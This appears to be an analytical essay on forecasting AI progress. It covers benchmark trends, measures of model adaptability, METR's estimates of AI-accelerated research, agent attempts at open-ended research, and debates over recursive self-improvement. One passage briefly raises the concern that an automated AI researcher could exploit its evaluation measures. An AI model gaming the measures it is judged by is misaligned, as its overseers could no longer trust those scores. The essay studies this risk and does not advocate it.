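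These results resemble what the argument about adaptability would predict, but there are two reasons for caution. Good judgment and fast learning are different abilities, even if experience often improves judgment. The new tasks also show that models are weaker at judgment, but without a long history of scores they can't show whether models are improving at it more slowly, and even a large gap could close quickly.

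The Epoch Capabilities Index also cannot measure an ability that none of its benchmarks requires, although practising for a single test distorts it less. When Epoch AI analysed whether AI progress had accelerated, it found faster growth on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for that test, too little to detect a change reliably.

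METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier growth rate may also have been unusually low, which would make the acceleration look larger.

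Other features of these tests can make progress look too slow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models with ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens and let them summarize their earlier work and submit answers repeatedly. The larger budgets substantially improved scores in several fields, and newer models usually scored higher than older ones with them. A trend measured at a small fixed budget can therefore flatten while models keep getting better at using longer attempts. Practice on the test task has the opposite effect and makes progress look too fast. Because these biases work in opposite directions, a forecaster cannot assume that benchmark trends overstate gains in real ability.

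### Models as researchers

Open-ended research is a more direct test of whether benchmark gains carry over to difficult jobs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model knows. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

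They scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing servers that kept crashing. People fixed a fault in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

The agents were weakest at deciding what to do. In the personas project, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on one after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change in the data, failed, and concluded that no method would work. Neither agent used half its budget for the model.

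The agents' response to criticism is the most informative evidence about their adaptability. Each agent could send drafts for review to a second copy of the model, which saw only the paper. This reviewer accepted no draft in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They didn't use the criticism to change the research design, though it could have improved the research.

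It is unclear whether this was a failure to learn. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators disagreed about whether it came from poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea. The experiment covers only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Nearly all the same failures appeared when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, so they were not specific to Opus 4.8. But neither run used Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which later did far better on ARC-AGI-3, so the result may already be out of date for the strongest models.

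METR found a related weakness in AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a clearly scored contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimates that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would buy an improvement of about 4%. Six AI models each started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000. Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

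METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. Below it, the AI system achieves more for the same money. METR's estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. In its earlier tests, agents also did well on small budgets but fell behind people on larger ones. This would be expected if agents learn less than people do from their earlier attempts, but they may just run out of good ideas sooner.

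The human cost is very uncertain, and the result also depends on the setup. Kirgis and colleagues list a larger automated search that the company Prime Intellect ran on the same competition. Its agents reportedly beat the human baseline. Agents may not need to learn as efficiently as people do if they have a clear score and enough attempts.

### Automating AI research without closing the gap

Poor adaptability would delay progress much less if AI systems could automate AI research despite it, because they could then help develop models that learn better. Patel now takes this view. On 13 November 2026, he wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

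In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel still maintains that current models learn poorly. He writes that a lack of "basic learning capabilities" makes them less productive, and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But he has changed his view of how much this matters for AI research. Researchers can quickly measure whether a new method lowers prediction loss, and a method that helps with one problem often helps with many others. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation. Patel therefore expects systems with a narrow talent for AI research to produce much more general successors.

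Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, objects that much of the difficulty lies in choosing a measure that models cannot exploit. Patel replies that researchers already have good ones, including the loss on unseen text. But Yano et al. and Han et al. found that a model with a higher loss after pretraining can do better after fine-tuning, so an automated researcher that looked only at the loss could reject changes that make models more adaptable.

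Patel also suggests measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and he calls this speed a key difference between people and current AI. But Astra already needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of the simple games in ARC-AGI-3. These September results weaken his claim as a general statement, though it may still hold for commercial video games, which are usually longer and more varied.

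Amodei gives a different reason to think that a lack of continual learning may not hold back progress. In a conversation with Patel, summarized in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he places learning from the prompt between human short-term and long-term learning. He also expects the skills models learn on checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks. Even if they did not, he thinks models could still do all the checkable work.

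METR's investigation of Anthropic provides some evidence that models can speed up research despite their weaknesses. METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check these conclusions properly.

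The company's researchers mainly used the models as assistants and still decided what to investigate and when to abandon an approach, so the speed-up doesn't show that research could continue without people. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving results on known measures. Patel's forecast may depend more on that share than on any current measurement of adaptability.

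Experts who agree on much else can still reach very different dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the odds that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts them at around 20%. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by next year, but his median date for full automation is 2040. He thinks AI that could learn to play any video game would still be far from able to do every job.

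### How earlier predictions fared

ARC Prize made two predictions about adaptation that the September results can help check. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines "capable of highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction". This claim was about machines that both adapt efficiently and use that ability to transform a field.

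Eight months later, Astra had learned unfamiliar games efficiently by ARC Prize's measure. That weakens the first half of the claim, at least in small, closed environments and if efficiency means using few actions. The games did not test the second half. ARC Prize notes that their rules and goals are fixed and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. It calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

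Recent mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can innovate. Patel cites hundreds of new results and OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Solving a problem that people have already stated is a great achievement, but it differs from inventing a new field, and Ord finds little evidence of AI doing that. Chollet and colleagues had expected AI to produce new scientific knowledge in fields that its training covered well, so their claim about paradigm-shifting innovation has not clearly failed, though it has not passed a hard test either.

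The second, more precise prediction failed. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it could win, but Astra needed fewer when it could keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize says the expectation still holds for brute-force methods, but it no longer holds for the best general models.

Other predictions have mixed records. In 2025, Patel expected continual learning to remain unsolved for several years, which has not yet been proved wrong. Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, which has only weeks left. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments, 12 collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that an agent would write an acceptable paper. Most expected failure, and for the right reasons, but nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering also expected the agents to get stuck on errors. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards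 Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

These few cases do not justify always forecasting faster progress. Predictions that AI would fail were often inaccurate for tasks with clear rules or a measurable result, but so far they have been more accurate for tasks that require deciding which question to pursue or whether an answer is good enough.

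### Adding adaptability to a forecast

To forecast adaptability separately, forecasters need to know how a model's performance changes with experience. Researchers could give a model a long series of related tasks in an unfamiliar setting, with the feedback a new employee would get. They would record its success after one, ten and a hundred tasks, and have people complete the same series for comparison. Snorkel AI's Continual Learning Bench already follows part of this design, but its six sequences are too few to estimate a trend.

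Researchers need to measure how much experience a model uses separately from how much computation it uses. A model that learns from three examples after days of calculation is adaptable in one sense but may be too expensive to use. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing different generations of models over the same wide range of computing budgets. For a learning test, researchers could also vary the number of examples. They would have to report the harness too, since one that deletes a model's earlier reasoning can make a good learner look poor.

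A forecast based only on time horizon will be too early if models take longer to reach the adaptability a job requires than the horizon it requires. Suppose a job involves projects that take a person 160 hours, and the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months. The horizon reaches 160 hours after about 13 months. Suppose the job also requires a model to learn the employer's routines from no more feedback than a person needs, and current models need eight times as much. If that multiple halves every year, models reach the human level after three years, almost two years later than the forecast based on the horizon alone. If it halves every three months, they reach it in nine months, and adaptability causes no delay.

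The factor of eight and both halving times are invented, and nobody has good measurements to replace them. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores took only six months, which is too short to establish a stable trend, and the games are much simpler than a job. Forecasters could instead try a wide range of rates and report how much the date changes. They should separately estimate how likely it is that automated research will close the gap sooner, because that depends on what AI research requires as well as on how models learn. If developers start updating models' weights during use, forecasters would also need to account for plasticity loss.

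METR's new tasks could soon provide a better estimate. If the next few generations of models improve at designing evaluations and judging arguments as quickly as they do at coding, there will be less reason to add years to forecasts based on time horizons. The case for later dates will be much stronger if models keep improving at coding but barely improve at the other two skills.
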